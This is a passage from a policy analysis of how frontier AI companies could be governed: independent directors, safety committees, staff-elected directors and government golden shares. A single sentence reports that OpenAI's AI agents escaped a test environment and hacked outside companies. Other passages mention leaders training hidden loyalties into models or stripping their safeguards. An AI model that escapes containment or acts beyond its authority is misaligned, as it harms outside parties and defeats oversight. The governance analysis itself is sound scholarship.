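SB 21 also makes it easier for a director to count as independent. If a director is not a party to the deal and qualifies under stock-exchange rules, a court must start from a strong presumption that the director is independent. Bebchuk and Kastiel add that the law stops shareholders from using requests for company records to obtain directors' emails and text messages, which might contain evidence of threats. The statute also narrows the definition of a controller. Someone who has neither a majority of the votes nor the right to choose most of the board now counts as a controller only with managerial power and at least a third of the votes, which is more than Musk's 21.9%.

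Bebchuk and Kastiel consider the law incoherent, because the controller can replace the directors in either kind of deal. They would still require a vote of the other shareholders on any conflicted decision that already needs a shareholder vote, such as a change to the company's charter. For other conflicted decisions, they would accept approval by directors whose appointment the other shareholders had backed. Fisch and Solomon (2024), in *Control and Its Discontents*, argue instead that the earlier Delaware rulings had become too strict with controllers outside freezeouts and similar deals, especially when controllers were merely acting as shareholders. Part of the case for less strict review is that people who own much of a company have good reason to manage it well. That argument is weaker when founders' control doesn't depend on their stake, as at Anthropic.

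SB 21 makes it easier to cleanse a plan like Meta's proposed non-voting shares. In 2017 a Delaware judge applied the double requirement to another company's plan to issue low-vote shares that would preserve its controller's power. Under SB 21, properly independent directors could cleanse such a plan on their own, even though the controller can replace them. A controller may also be able to move the company out of Delaware. In February 2025 the Delaware Supreme Court allowed TripAdvisor's move to Nevada without an entire fairness review, because it considered the claimed benefit to the controller, a lower risk of lawsuits, too speculative.

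Courts wouldn't apply these tests to most decisions about AI safety. A founder who launches a model too early is not selling the company anything or setting his own pay, so a court would ordinarily apply the business judgment rule and would not ask whether the launch was wise. Independent directors could restrain him there only if the company's documents or a new law gave them the power.

### A compulsory safety committee

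Fan and Nguyen (2025), in *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*, propose state laws requiring AI startups to set up a board committee on AI safety, modelled on the audit, pay and nominating committees of listed companies. The committee would have three members, all independent directors and experts in AI safety. Fan and Nguyen suggest that the National Venture Capital Association could keep a public list of candidates.

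The committee would follow developments in AI risk with help from inside and outside experts. It would review a set of safety rules, recommend them to the full board and require periodic audits to check that managers followed them. Its responsibilities would include superalignment, OpenAI's name for the problem of controlling AI systems that are more capable than humans. Fan and Nguyen take the departure of safety researchers from OpenAI in 2024 as evidence that the company's combination of a nonprofit and a business had failed. They acknowledge that a committee would cost startups money, but consider the danger serious enough to justify the expense.

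Expert members would help with the information problem, and a legal requirement would stop a founder from abolishing the committee. But the proposal doesn't specify who would elect the members or how they would be protected from removal. At Meta, the controlling founder could choose three real experts and replace them once they became inconvenient. The committee would also mostly make recommendations, and the proposal specifies no power as strong as that of OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which can halt a release. A list of candidates kept by investors might also favour investors' interests. The proposal would work better if the committee could veto named decisions and if its members were subject to the re-election rule that Bebchuk and Hamdani favour, adapted so that a body with a safety mission makes the choice.

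### When independent directors have held out

In 2012, a committee of independent directors at Google negotiated some protections for other shareholders before approving the founders' plan for non-voting stock. After a lawsuit, a settlement barred the company from waiving certain restrictions on the founders unless a committee of at least two independent directors had considered and approved the waiver. The founders still got their new shares. The directors had the most effect where a document required their consent to a specific action and a court could enforce that requirement.

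At the food company Dole, two outside directors opposed a plan by the controlling shareholder, David Murdock, for the company to buy back some of its own shares, and he threatened one of them. This shows that some directors will resist even when they could lose their seats. When Murdock later bought out the other shareholders, an independent committee bargained with him over the price. The committee tried to do its job, but a Delaware judge found in 2015 that Dole's president had given it false forecasts. The judge held the president and Murdock liable for about $148 million.

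In November 2023, Altman could not vote out the members of OpenAI's board. Most independent directors lack this protection, but it was not enough when the founder could take the staff with him. The board dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with its members. Within three days, according to Fan and Nguyen, nearly 670 of the company's 700 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, which had assured them of jobs. Altman returned, and of the four directors who had remained after his dismissal, only Adam D'Angelo joined the new board.

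These are a few well-known disputes, and cases where directors restrained a founder quietly may have gone unreported. They suggest that independent directors can restrain a founder when he cannot remove them, a specific decision needs their consent, and they have reliable information that he doesn't control. A court or another outside body must also be willing to enforce their decision while the damage can still be reversed, and the company must be able to keep running if he leaves. Where the founder elects the directors and supplies their information, they are likely to approve what he wants, even if they meet every formal rule on independence. Musk owned too little of Tesla to elect its board alone, but his standing and his close ties to directors had a similar effect.

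## Directors elected by staff

Unlike most independent directors at a founder-controlled company, a director elected by staff doesn't owe the seat to the founder and may already know what the company is building. German law has given employees the right to elect some members of a company's board since the early 1950s, a system called codetermination. Anthropic, OpenAI, Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX have no staff-elected directors, so the case for them at a frontier AI company rests on argument and on evidence from other industries.

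### What employees know and what they can refuse

A researcher who helped to train a model starts with knowledge that outside directors lack. She may know that a safety test ended early, or that a few executives have been using a system that nobody else can open. Brookings' *Researchers United*, an early 2025 commentary by a venture capitalist who invests in AI, argues that employees may spot flaws before leaders do and know which fixes would backfire. Still, any one employee sees only part of a large company, especially where security rules keep teams apart.

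Employees also risk less by objecting while their skills are scarce. The commentary cites one technologist's estimate that perhaps 100 people in the world knew how to make a state-of-the-art model, and puts pay for standout researchers at $5 million a year or more. The figure of 100 is hearsay, and the commentary acknowledges that the number has grown, that probably no single employee could stop a release, and that others replace those who resign.

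The last argument follows from Forethought's account of how a leader might misuse AI. Somebody has to train the hidden loyalty into a model or remove its safeguards, and if enough of the staff refuse, the plan fails. But an engineer who refuses alone may just lose the task to a colleague, and may never learn that others had doubts too. A director they all trust could combine their accounts and take them to the rest of the board. Employees won't always favour restraint, though. In November 2023 OpenAI's staff used their power to bring back the chief executive the board had dismissed.

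### Proposals to give staff a vote

The Collective Intelligence Project's *Shared Code* suggests changes that frontier AI companies could make without waiting for a law. They could give worker-run committees more say over decisions that managers usually make, and give workers board seats on the German model. The proposal favours broad representation, from elite engineers to the people who test products and answer support requests.

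Schneider, Siddarth and Stein's main corporate example in their proposal is Ginkgo Bioworks, a biotechnology firm that went public in 2021 with a class of employee shares carrying ten times the votes of common stock. They expect employees to gain majority control of its board in time. Whether that would restrain a founder depends on who holds the shares. A founder who still works at the company may count as an employee and may own far more of these shares than anyone else.

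A company can choose to let its staff elect directors. It is harder for a state to require this, because the requirement would conflict with federal labour law. The Roosevelt Institute (2020) concludes that a general requirement would have to come from Congress.

The *Accountable Capitalism Act* (2024), which Senator Elizabeth Warren reintroduced in the U.S. Senate in December 2024, would let employees elect at least two fifths of the directors at any company with more than $1 billion in yearly gross receipts. A company that failed to comply for 180 days would owe between $50,000 and $100,000 a day, or at most $36.5 million a year, which a large AI company could treat as a business expense. The stronger threat is that the government could revoke the federal charter that the bill would require such companies to hold.

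Representative Jesús García and two colleagues introduced the *Reward Work Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives on 30 April 2026. According to *Reward Work Act*, a summary by the legislation tracker PRIA, employees of companies listed on national exchanges would elect at least a third of the directors, with one vote per employee. The bill would not apply to OpenAI while the company stays private. Warren's bill lapsed at the end of the Congress in which it was introduced, and PRIA lists no votes on García's.

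Either fraction would give staff three of Anthropic's seven seats. The Long-Term Benefit Trust now fills four, and the founders' votes decide the other three. The founders would elect nobody if staff took their three seats, and the trust would lose its majority if staff took even one of its four. Anthropic could enlarge the board instead, but on a board of eleven with four staff directors, the trust's four directors would be a minority. A designer who wants both a trust and staff seats has to decide in advance whose share of the board to reduce.

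### How German codetermination works

A German stock corporation has two boards. The executive board runs the business. The supervisory board appoints the executives, monitors them, sets their pay and can dismiss them, and it often has to approve large investments. Worker directors sit on the supervisory board and have the same powers as the members elected by shareholders.

The number of worker seats depends mainly on headcount. Most firms with up to 500 employees have none. From 501 to 2,000 employees, workers elect a third of the board. Above 2,000 they elect half, but the chair, who usually represents the shareholders, can break a tie. On a board of 20, a united staff side can force a ten-to-ten tie, but the chair then decides against them, so they need an ally on the shareholders' side to win. A 1951 law introduced full parity for coal, mining and steel firms with more than 1,000 employees.

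Employees vote by secret ballot, and every vote counts equally. The works council, a separate elected body with rights over working hours, safety and staffing changes, organises the election. In firms with more than 2,000 employees, managers also vote, and at least one director represents them. In larger firms, unions can also nominate candidates from outside the company.

*Labor in the Boardroom* (Jäger, Schoefer and Heining, 2021), a study of what these seats change, cites reports that supervisory boards usually vote unanimously. This may be because the two sides settle their differences before the vote, which would give worker directors some actual authority even though they are a minority. Worker directors may also go along with decisions they can't stop.

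American companies have a single board, and the chief executive usually sits on it. A staff director would have to question her own boss in person, so she would need meetings without executives more than a German worker director does.

| Rule | Staff share of the board | Companies covered |
| --- | --- | --- |
| German one-third rule | One third | 501 to 2,000 employees, plus most stock corporations founded before August 1994 |
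| German half rule | Half, with a casting vote for the chair | More than 2,000 employees |
| Accountable Capitalism Act | At least two fifths | More than $1 billion in yearly gross receipts |
| Reward Work Act | At least one third | Listed on a national stock exchange |

### The 1994 reform

Firms with worker directors tend to be larger than firms without them, so simply comparing the two groups reveals little about the directors' effect. A political compromise in Germany made a better comparison possible. Until 1994, nearly every stock corporation, however small, had to give workers a third of the seats on its supervisory board. Parliament then abolished the requirement for small stock corporations incorporated on or after 10 August 1994, but kept it for those that already existed. An older firm can't avoid the requirement by re-incorporating as a new stock corporation. Two similar companies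 founded a few months apart could therefore have different boards for decades.

Jäger and colleagues compared firms incorporated within two years on either side of that date. They found no sign that founders had delayed incorporation to avoid worker directors, or that firms with worker directors closed more often. As a further check, they looked at limited liability companies of the same ages, whose rules hadn't changed. The August 2020 version of their paper gives these estimates for firms that had to have worker directors:

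- Wages were 0.4% to 2.3% higher, too little to distinguish from no effect. The main comparisons rule out a gain of more than 4%.
- Value added per worker was 2% to 8% higher.
- The share of income going to workers was about three percentage points lower, against 73% in the comparison firms, but the standard error was just as large.
- Firms had more fixed capital, such as buildings and machinery, and showed no clear change in profits, revenue or employment.

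A summary of the working paper by Jäger and colleagues puts the difference in long-term capital at 40% to 50%. This is evidence against an old objection to codetermination, that owners will stop investing because workers will use their seats to take the returns on new investment. But the seats didn't noticeably increase workers' bargaining power over pay. In both groups of firms, a 10% rise in value added per worker went with a wage rise of about 0.7%.

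The results suggest that staff-elected directors cost companies little but may also give staff little power. The paper also cites a 1981 study by Svejnar, which found that average wages rose 6% after coal and steel firms adopted full parity, and a 1993 study by FitzRoy and Kraft, which found small effects on labour costs when large firms moved to half the seats. More seats may bring more influence, but Svejnar's result is less secure than the 1994 comparison because he relied on industry averages.

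The Cato Institute's *Labor in the Boardroom*, a brief based on the same research, suggests that the wage findings may hold outside Germany because the pattern was similar across industries. Fewer than 7% of the newer stock corporations in the sample reached 500 employees, and the study didn't examine whether worker directors ever stopped executives from doing something dangerous. It gives little reason to expect that giving staff a third of the seats would either ruin a company or restrain its founder.

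### Would staff vote for their own payout?

Researchers at AI companies often own shares, and a decision to delay a product could lower the value of those shares. The German result on wages doesn't remove this worry, because an employee with shares can gain from a risky launch without a pay rise. Shared Code itself warns that staff may not act in the public interest when a few elite employees could make a great deal of money. Some lawyers call the wider problem "amoral drift", in which the money at stake pulls a company away from its social purpose.

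Employees' public statements suggest that owning shares doesn't determine how they would vote. On 28 July 2026, staff at frontier AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". A week earlier, OpenAI had revealed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and hacked at least two outside companies, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) counted 1,134 signatories on the first day, and Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026) reported over 1,200 a day later.

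The open letter reproduced in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* asks the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The Decoder notes that it asks for the ability to slow down and doesn't call for a pause. Slower development would probably cost many signatories money. But the letter is weak evidence that staff will defy their managers, because Anthropic's chief executive signed it and OpenAI endorsed it in a company statement that thezvi also quotes. Tools that slowed every company at once would also spare the signatories' employers the disadvantage of slowing down alone.

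Nearly 1,000 Google and OpenAI employees urged their companies to resist pressure from the Pentagon for looser limits on military AI, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. Both companies were reportedly negotiating an arrangement that Anthropic had refused, so these employees were opposing business their employers wanted. But Google alone has well over 100,000 employees, so the signatories could not have won a company-wide election by themselves.

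The voting rule affects how much the payout matters. Suppose 100 senior researchers own 100,000 shares each and 900 other employees own 5,000 each. The researchers would cast 69% of the votes if each share carried one vote, but only 10% if each person had one vote. Voting by person gives less weight to those with the most to gain from a high share price, and it stops a founder on the payroll from outvoting everyone else. Staff directors could also abstain from votes on their colleagues' pay and on sales of employee shares. These rules reduce the conflict of interest but can't remove it, because the other 900 employees own shares too.

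### Who should vote?

Giving each employee one vote may also leave the people who train and test models in the minority. A salesperson whose bonus depends on a launch may want it sooner than the researcher who ran the safety tests does. At Alphabet, most voters would not work at Google DeepMind, and at SpaceX, people who build rockets and satellites could outvote those who work on xAI's models.

One option is to reserve a seat for research and safety staff and let everyone else elect the other staff directors. Germany similarly reserves a seat for managers in its largest firms. Management must not decide who belongs to which group, or it could move friendly employees into the research group before an election. Another option is to let only research staff vote, but they have the largest shareholdings, and this would exclude support staff, who may be the first to hear how customers misuse a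 product.

The bills differ on who counts as an employee. Warren's includes independent contractors and interns but excludes management officials, so it would give a vote to contractors whom an AI company hires directly to rate its models' answers. Read literally, its definition also covers job applicants, a problem that the regulators who write the election rules would presumably have to resolve. The U.S. Senate's 2019 version of García's bill, the *Reward Work Act*, uses the definition in the National Labor Relations Act, which leaves out contractors and supervisors. At an AI company, that might exclude senior researchers who lead teams. A minimum period of service, such as a year, would make it harder for a founder to hire loyal voters just before a ballot.

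### Protecting voters and directors

Managers can dismiss the people who organise a campaign, or punish one candidate to deter others. Researchers with scarce skills have some protection because a rival would hire them quickly, but support staff and contractors have much less.

A secret ballot protects voters. Leading executives supported the letter "Pacing the Frontier", yet 267 of the 1,134 people on the first day's list withheld their names, according to a copy by akrolsmir (2026). Employees who want to vote against their chief executive have more reason to want anonymity. American companies have no works council to run the election, so an outside organisation should run it. It should publish only company-wide totals, or totals for large groups, because the result for a team of eight could reveal how its members voted.

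Candidates can't be anonymous, so managers could retaliate against them. Warren's bill would require just cause to dismiss an employee who serves as a director, but it would not protect a losing candidate or a colleague who campaigned for the winner. A company's own rules could extend the protection to candidates and their nominators, and keep it in force for a few years after a director leaves the board. The rules could also let a director who is dismissed from her job keep her board seat until her term ends, so that managers couldn't remove a troublesome director by closing her team.

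### Access to information

A staff director knows her own team's work but may know little about the rest of the company. Warren's bill would give employees everything the company must disclose to its shareholders. This would help her understand the company's finances, but it would probably not include the results of tests of a model's hacking ability. She needs the same papers as the rest of the board, the full results of safety tests and a right to speak privately with any employee. The board seat itself also seems to help. In interviews cited by Jäger and colleagues, German worker directors who also served on works councils said that being on the board gave them an information advantage.

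A director elected by staff would also have to keep secrets from the people who elected her. If she votes to delay a model because it can break into power grids, she can't explain her reasons to thousands of colleagues, since some may leave for a competitor. Staff could judge her on her votes and on short public reasons, as with independent directors. She could also discuss the details with a few employees who already have access to the model.

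### What happens when AI replaces the staff

Automation could weaken staff directors even if nobody changes the rules. Suppose a company has 3,000 employees and AI systems gradually take over most of their work. When 60 remain, 31 votes are enough to win any two-candidate election, and managers have chosen which 60 to keep. Once AI can do researchers' jobs, scarcity no longer protects them either, and the Brookings commentary's prediction that their power would grow with the technology seems wrong. According to The Decoder, "Pacing the Frontier" says that leading companies believe they are close to automating AI research. If they are right, the signatories could lose much of their influence over those companies.

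German law would make the loss worse, because it ties seats to headcount. If a company founded after 1994 shrank from 2,500 employees to 450, its workers would go from electing half the board to electing no directors. A threshold based on receipts, as in Warren's bill, keeps an automated company within the rule. This preserves the seats but doesn't ensure that the remaining voters are independent.

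The company's governing documents could therefore set a point at which the electorate changes, for instance when headcount falls below half its highest level. Former employees might then keep their votes for five years. They would be harder to pressure, although their knowledge would go out of date and some would work for competitors. Alternatively, an outside body that the founder doesn't control could fill the seats, but the board would then lose the inside knowledge that justified those seats. In either case, managers should not be able to change the rule alone. Employees are in the best position to demand such a rule while the company still needs them.

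## Government-appointed directors and golden shares

If automation leaves a company with too few employees to elect independent directors, a government could fill those seats. The government doesn't owe its position to the company and can write its rights into law. American politicians spent much of 2026 arguing over public ownership of AI companies, but people in the debate often confuse three arrangements that give a government very different amounts of control.

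A passive stake gives the government part of the company's value but little or no say in how managers run it. A board seat gives it one vote among several and access to board papers. A golden share lets it veto specified decisions, however little the share is worth. An arrangement can redistribute AI's economic gains without strengthening public oversight, or the reverse, and Wu (2026), in *Scaling Sovereign Wealth*, asks which of the available mechanisms do each.

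| Arrangement | Government's share of the equity | Directors | Vetoes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Intel stake, 2025 | About 10% | None | None |
| OpenAI's reported proposal, 2026 | 5% of each leading AI company | None, on ordinary terms | None, on ordinary terms |
| U.S. Steel golden share, 2025 | None | One | Ten kinds of decision |
| S. 4825, a Senate bill of 2026 | 50% | As many as half the votes can elect | Anything that needs a majority of all votes |

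### Stakes with little control

In August 2025 the US government agreed to provide the chipmaker Intel with up to $8.9 billion for roughly a tenth of the company. It received no board seat, according to CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*, and it would vote with the board on most matters, according to Intel's announcement. The government's shares would therefore usually help the directors in a dispute with other shareholders.

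The president had influence over Intel without any of this. According to CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*, days before announcing the deal, Trump called for Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, to resign. He then suggested the 10% stake to Tan, who agreed. The article also describes the White House as instrumental in restoring Jensen Huang as head of Nvidia, while Trump was still considering whether to buy into the company. In both cases the government had more authority than its shareholding would suggest.

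OpenAI's version is smaller. Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*, cites a Financial Times report that Altman suggested that leading AI companies each give 5% of their equity to American sovereign funds. With ordinary shareholder voting rights, the government could not elect any directors at OpenAI, because the foundation alone appoints them. At Anthropic, 5% of the Class A shares would carry about 2.5% of the general vote. At Meta, Zuckerberg could outvote the government twelve to one. Trump has since told TIME that he "might" take stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, but that doesn't settle what rights would come with them.

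Owning a stake in an AI company may even make a government a weaker check on it. Schneier on Security's *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (2026) argues that Norway's large oil holdings haven't made oil companies greener, and that the state's dependence on those holdings has held back its climate policy. A treasury that earns money from each successful AI launch has a similar reason not to delay one. LPE Project's *Intel and the New State Capitalism* makes a related complaint, calling the Intel arrangement "corporate capture".

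### The American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act

Senator Bernie Sanders introduced S. 4825, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, on 18 June 2026. The bill would require any company with more than $200 million in yearly gross receipts from AI to give the Treasury half its equity. The definition covers data centres, computing equipment, advanced robotics and models trained with at least 10^25 operations, so the bill would reach chipmakers as well as frontier AI companies.

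The company would pay in new shares. American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition*, a critical analysis from a think tank, gives the example of a company with 100 shares, which would have to issue 100 more to the Treasury. Existing shareholders would keep their shares but own half as much of the company. The government would get half of every class, including founders' high-vote shares. At Meta, Zuckerberg's share of the votes would fall from 61% to about 30.5%, other shareholders would have 19.5%, and the government would have 50%.

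A government with exactly half the votes can block a proposal but can't pass one that every other shareholder opposes. In practice some shareholders don't vote, so the government would usually win. Abdul for Senate's *First, Do No Harm* (2026), the platform of a Michigan Senate candidate, asks for democratic control of half the board plus one, which avoids a possible tie.

The rule would also weaken bodies that already restrain founders. If Anthropic's trust and the OpenAI Foundation hold their powers over directors through special classes of shares, the government would receive half the shares in those classes too. It could then deadlock appointments that the trust or the foundation now makes alone. The bill has no exception for shares that exist to protect a safety mission.

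Companies with other businesses would have 90 days to split off their AI work. Alphabet would have to separate Google DeepMind from its search business, and SpaceX would have to separate xAI from its rocket business. A designer would then have a distinct AI company to work with, though 90 days is very little time to divide staff, computers and contracts.

#### Who would cast the votes

Under S. 4825, an Independent Commission for Democratic AI would vote the government's shares. The president would appoint its seven members with the Senate's consent, choosing four from lists supplied by the Senate majority leader and three from lists supplied by the Speaker of the House. The bill only requires these leaders to consult senior committee members, including the opposition's, on five of the seats, although *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from Sen.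 Bernie Sanders' office, calls the lists bipartisan.

No more than four of the seven commissioners could belong to one party. A party that held the presidency and both chambers could still choose all seven by picking four of its own members and three sympathetic nonmembers. Four would be a majority, although the bill doesn't set a quorum or a voting rule.

The rules on conflicts of interest are stricter. Commissioners couldn't own shares in the companies they oversee, have worked for one in the previous two years, or take a job with one for five years after leaving. They would serve five-year terms, and the president could dismiss them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. The bill doesn't stagger these terms, so most seats would probably fall vacant at about the same time.

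The commission would have to elect as many of its own representatives as it could to each company's board. The representatives would pursue five goals: worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency. The bill would protect them from lawsuits when they put these goals ahead of profit, removing one pressure that ordinary directors face. But the bill doesn't rank the goals, so a representative deciding whether to delay a profitable but risky model could cite public safety for waiting or financial solvency for going ahead.

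The bill also lists no decisions that need the commission's consent, so the commission's representatives could restrict internal deployment or access to model weights only by winning a board vote. The bill forbids the commission from using its shares to coordinate how rival companies compete. American Action Forum doubts that anyone could enforce this ban when every representative has the same goals. If the ban did work, it could prevent the commission from slowing all the companies together.

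#### The dividend problem

Sanders's office estimates that the fund would be worth $7 trillion and could start by paying every American more than $1,000 a year. The bill authorises yearly spending of 5% of the fund's value, or $350 billion at that estimate, provided the payments don't require the fund to sell its shares. The fund would own half of each company, so the companies would have to pay about $700 billion in total dividends for it to receive that much. If they paid less, the payments to Americans would be smaller than promised. Commissioners would then face pressure to raise profits, and voters who relied on the payments might blame them for delaying a model.

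Supporters can reply that a stock tax passed by Congress would be more accountable and transparent than a series of private deals, and would include rules on conflicts of interest. *Should the Government Control the Major AI Firms* (Avi-Yonah, 2026) sets out this argument, which is a fair criticism of the Intel stake. The Trump administration has acquired stakes in 41 companies, according to a Cato Institute count reported by CBS News, and a Cato analyst says it did so without congressional approval.

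BillTrack50's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026) lists a single sponsor for the bill and no action since the Senate referred it to the Finance Committee the day it was introduced. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) described it as unlikely to pass a Republican Congress. The bill will lapse in January 2027, when Democrats take control of the new Congress. Sanders could reintroduce it, but Trump could veto it.

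### U.S. Steel's golden share

A government can have substantial control over a company without a financial stake in it, as the U.S. government does with U.S. Steel. In January 2025, President Biden blocked the Japanese steelmaker Nippon Steel from buying the company. President Trump allowed the purchase in June, on condition that the companies sign a national security agreement, which gave the government a golden share. The share pays no dividends, and the government can't transfer it (Friedman, McAllister and colleagues, 2025, *Nippon Steel and U. S. Steel Announce Finalized Merger Agreement*). It lets the government appoint and remove one director and block certain decisions.

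Techdirt's *Corporate Deal Making Made Easy* reprints the clause from the company's charter. Without written consent, U.S. Steel may not:

- change its charter, except as the security agreement allows;
- change its name, move its headquarters from Pittsburgh or move its legal home abroad;
- reduce or delay promised investment;
- close, idle or sell its Granite City plant before June 2027, or its other plants before June 2035, except temporarily or in an emergency;
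- ignore the government's recommendations on trade cases;
- make a material acquisition of an American business that competes with it or its suppliers;
- price its steel, on average over six months, below 85% of a published index;
- take direct financial help from the Japanese government, with some exceptions;
- cut employees' base salaries before June 2030;
- make material changes to where it gets steel and raw materials, unless they are meant to benefit the company, its operations or its customers.

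Most of these items are specific enough for managers to know when they need consent. The item on trade cases is broader than a veto, because it obliges the company to do what the government recommends. The company also needs consent to change the charter that contains the list, so it cannot remove items on its own.

Any act that lacks the golden shareholder's required consent is void. This remedy suits a merger or a change of name, which a court can treat as never having happened, but it would do little once an AI company had released a model's weights. A golden share covering that decision would also need technical controls to prevent anyone from releasing the weights before the shareholder consents.

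#### Who holds it

The charter requires consent from Donald Trump, by name, or his designee while he is president, and from the Treasury and Commerce departments under any other president. The White House told Spotlight PA (2025) that the share belongs to "whoever the president is", but the charter doesn't give any other president the power to consent personally.

Trump (2025), in *Letter From the President to United States Steel Corporation*, wrote that he holds the share. He designated William Kimmitt, an under secretary of commerce, to exercise its powers and appointed David Shapiro, a lawyer in the same department, as its director. Both serve while they work for the government, unless Trump decides otherwise, so Shapiro isn't independent of the president, though he may be independent of Nippon Steel. AIST's *U. S. Steel Announces its Board of Directors* (2025) lists seven directors before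 Shapiro's appointment. If nobody left to make room for him, he has one vote in eight, so nearly all the share's power is in its vetoes.

#### How the government has used it

In September 2025 U.S. Steel dropped a plan to stop processing steel at Granite City, Illinois. Fortune (2025) called this another development in the government's control over private industrial decisions. Trump claimed to have vetoed the plan, but the company's chief executive, David Burritt, denied it in CBS News' *CEO David Burritt says U.S. Steel "absolutely" still an American company*. Burritt also told Semafor, in *US Steel CEO says Nippon deal is paying off* (2026), that the golden share hadn't changed the company's strategy.

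Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, was less clear when a reporter asked him in June 2026 whether the government had exercised the share in its first year. He answered "a little bit," according to CBS News' *Howard Lutnick, commerce secretary, talks U.S. Steel and "golden share"*, but then indicated that the government hadn't needed to because the two sides usually agreed. He said Burritt could settle matters with a short call to him or Trump.

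These accounts can all be roughly true. Managers who know that a president may refuse consent will probably ask what he wants before they propose anything. The veto then changes decisions without anyone using it, and the public can't tell which decisions it changed. PBS's *Nippon Steel finalizes $15 billion buyout of U.S. Steel* reports that the companies didn't release the security agreement. In an August 2025 letter published by the Office of Rep. Mrvan (2025), members of Congress from steel-producing districts complained of a "lack of clarity" about how the share would work.

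The share also affects people who have no say in its use. Portside's *United Steelworker Talks Test Reach of Trump ‘Golden Share’ Deal* (2026) describes how it gave the steelworkers' union some job protections before bargaining began over a new contract. But the share doesn't stop the company from moving work to non-union plants in the United States. Alvin Velazquez, a law professor, called it a "wild card" under a president not committed to unions. Lee Howard Adler, a labour scholar, said the constraints slowed negotiations. Safety researchers who relied on a president's veto would have a similar problem, because the next president might have different priorities.

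The government could demand these terms because it could block a foreign purchase, a power it wouldn't have over an American AI company that wasn't for sale to foreigners. According to American Action Forum's *AI Brought to You by the Feds*, the administration has obtained stakes in other companies through the Defense Production Act, the CHIPS Act and the conversion of government loans. A company might also offer a golden share in return for a contract. The company and the government would then both have a reason to choose terms that suited them, so a designer should prefer terms Congress had written in advance.

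### What European courts accept

Many European governments kept golden shares in companies they privatised. The European Union's Court of Justice has struck down several of these shares because they discouraged investors from other member states. A government can defend such a share by showing that it protects a legitimate public interest and goes no further than necessary.

In *Commission v France* (June 2002), the European Court of Justice reviewed France's golden share in the oil company Elf-Aquitaine. Investors needed a minister's approval before their holdings passed certain sizes, and the minister could oppose the sale of some subsidiaries. The court accepted that France had a legitimate interest in securing oil supplies during a crisis, but ruled against the share because investors had no precise, objective criteria for predicting a refusal.

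In *Commission v Belgium*, the court upheld golden shares in two energy companies, Distrigaz and a pipeline operator. The Belgian minister could oppose only certain decisions about strategic assets, such as the sale of pipelines, and only if they threatened the country's energy policy. A company's decision stood unless the minister opposed it within strict time limits and gave formal reasons, which the company could challenge in court.

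The court applied similar reasoning to government-appointed board seats. A German law let the federal government and the state of Lower Saxony each appoint two members to Volkswagen's supervisory board, as long as they held shares. In *Commission v Germany* (2007), the court ruled that this gave them more influence than their investment would normally bring and could deter other investors. In a 2003 case about the airport operator BAA, it also rejected the British government's argument that a golden share was just an ordinary term of private company law.

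The Belgian conditions are a useful test, although these judgments don't bind the United States and the court was protecting investment rather than assessing whether public vetoes improved decisions. The U.S. Steel clause is specific about many decisions, as Belgium's rules were, but it requires consent in advance and contains no deadline, no duty to give reasons and no general standard for refusing. An AI company would also need a different default for some decisions. Belgium could let a sale proceed if its minister didn't respond, but a company shouldn't be allowed to release model weights on that basis, because nobody can recall them afterwards.

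### Earlier public directors

American presidents have appointed directors to private companies. The Pacific Railroad Act of 1862 let the president appoint two directors to the board of the Union Pacific, a railway that depended on public land and loans. Congress raised the number to five in 1864. These directors couldn't own the company's stock, had a place on every committee and reported to the Secretary of the Interior. Modern reformers want several of the same protections.

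Government directors on the Union Pacific's board didn't prevent the Crédit Mobilier scandal. Insiders had the railway pay inflated prices to a construction company they controlled, and members of Congress got shares in the construction company on favourable terms. One of them, James Brooks, was also a government director of the railway. The House of Representatives censured him in 1873. The government directors held only about a quarter of the seats, so even the honest ones could report a bad contract but not block it.

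In 1962 Congress created Comsat, a private company that would run satellite communications. The president appointed three of its fifteen directors with the Senate's consent, telecommunications carriers chose six, and the other shareholders chose six. The president's directors could have broken a tie between the other two groups, but the law didn't specify which public interests they should defend. In a 1965 Harvard Law Review article, the legal scholar Herman Schwartz was sceptical about what such directors could achieve.

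Neither case provides good evidence that public directors changed important decisions. These failures suggest that one or two public directors without a veto would mainly keep the government informed. They don't show that the government's representatives under S. 4825 would also fail, because those representatives would have more votes and clearer instructions.

### The danger from the state itself

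Heads of state are also on Forethought's list of likely usurpers, and a president already commands the armed forces. If he wanted military systems that obeyed him alone, a company's refusal to build them might be one of the last obstacles. Giving him control of the company's board could remove it, because the directors he appointed could vote to change the models' rules and dismiss a chief executive who objected.

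A veto is less dangerous because it doesn't let the president order the company to build anything. But he could refuse consent to something the company badly needed, such as a new investment, until it agreed to remove a safeguard. The more decisions his veto covers, the more chances he has to do this.

David Sacks, an investor who has advised Trump on AI, warns about state control of information. Many people now learn about politics and current events from AI systems, so a government that influenced the rules those systems follow could change what people read without passing a censorship law or telling anyone. This objection applies most strongly to a government-appointed board majority, but a veto over changes to a model's rules could have a similar effect if officials refused every change they found politically inconvenient.

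Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry, raises the concern that foreign governments and businesses may not trust or want to depend on a system whose maker answers to the White House. American politicians have shown similar distrust of China. Techdirt quotes Senator Lindsey Graham promising a law to remove companies with Chinese golden shares from American stock exchanges. American law can already compel companies to hand over data, which gives foreigners some reason for distrust, and a golden share would add another.

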